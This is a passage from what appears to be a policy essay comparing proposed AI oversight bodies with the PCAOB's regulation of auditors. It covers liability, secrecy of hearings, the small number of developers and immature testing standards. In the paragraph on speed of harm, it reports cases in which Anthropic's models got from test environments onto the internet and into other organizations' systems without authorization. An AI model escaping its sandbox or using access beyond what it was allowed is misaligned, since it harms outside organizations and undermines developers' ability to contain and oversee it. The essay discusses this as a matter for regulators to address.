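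Private lawsuits would reduce that dependence. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, so an injured company could sue even if no official wanted to act. This would lead to a lot of litigation, some of it weak, and a developer facing such suits may tell its engineers to write less down. Accounting firms have complained of the same problems for decades. Lawsuits also come after the damage, when money may be a poor remedy.

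Judges will also struggle with the technical questions. Even specialists find it hard to tell whether 7 failures in 50 trials show a dangerous tendency or a broken script. A court could appoint its own expert, but the field is so small that most candidates will have worked for one of the developers or will hope to do so.

### Where the comparison with auditing fails

The PCAOB supervises far more firms than an AI body would. It could move to revoke 97 registrations in one month, while the White House accord has only six signatories. The PCAOB could publish a yearly count of charges and dismissals without revealing who was charged, but an AI body probably could not. With so few developers, a report of one pending charge would quickly lead people to guess which company was accused, and might hurt all six. That favors naming the accused developer at the start, so that suspicion does not fall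 on the others.

It would also be hard to tell whether sanctions worked. Researchers could look for a deterrent effect in auditing by comparing many small firms, but six AI companies are too few for that kind of comparison.

A handful of rich companies can also shape the rules, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Legislators should listen to developers, who know their systems best, but auditing offers a warning. The SEC worked out its 2002 plan for a new regulator in private with the five largest audit firms. Auditing is similarly concentrated today, with four firms dominating the audits of large companies.

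Security is a bigger difference, because publishing a prompt that made a model write malicious code might help criminals, while publishing an auditor's failure to check forty invoices would not. An AI body therefore has a better reason than the PCAOB for closed hearings, but only for part of the evidence. The PCAOB's rule covers the accused firm's identity and the existence of the case, which would be as harmless to reveal about an AI developer as about an accountant.

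An AI model can also do damage within hours, even before its release, whereas a bad audit usually misleads investors for months or years and the company can later correct its accounts. Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic's models got from test environments onto the internet and into other organizations' systems without authorization. Auditors look mainly at last year's figures, but AI inspectors would have to examine systems that developers are still changing, including ones that only the developer's staff can use. Laws that focus on the moment of sale will miss some of this. The SAFE draft covers testing before internal use, and the July FRONTIER text requires verifiers to assess it as well. The speed of possible harm is also an argument against SAFE's timetable, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would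 begin almost at once.

The hardest difference to remove by law is AI's lack of settled standards. When the PCAOB opened, it could adopt auditing standards that the profession had been writing for decades. An accountant who signs off without enough evidence has broken a known rule, even if experts argue about the details. AI has no comparable agreement on how many trials are enough, or on what a failure in a simulated office implies about a real one. Under the July FRONTIER text, a model's safeguards are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model meets that test, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

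An AI body would therefore have trouble proving that a developer had tested too little, at least for some years. If it built its first cases on that charge, it might lose many of them in public. It would do better to start with conduct it can judge without mature science, such as deleting records, refusing access or publishing a result that the developer's own files contradict. The PCAOB has collected some of its largest fines on charges of that kind, in its exam-cheating cases.
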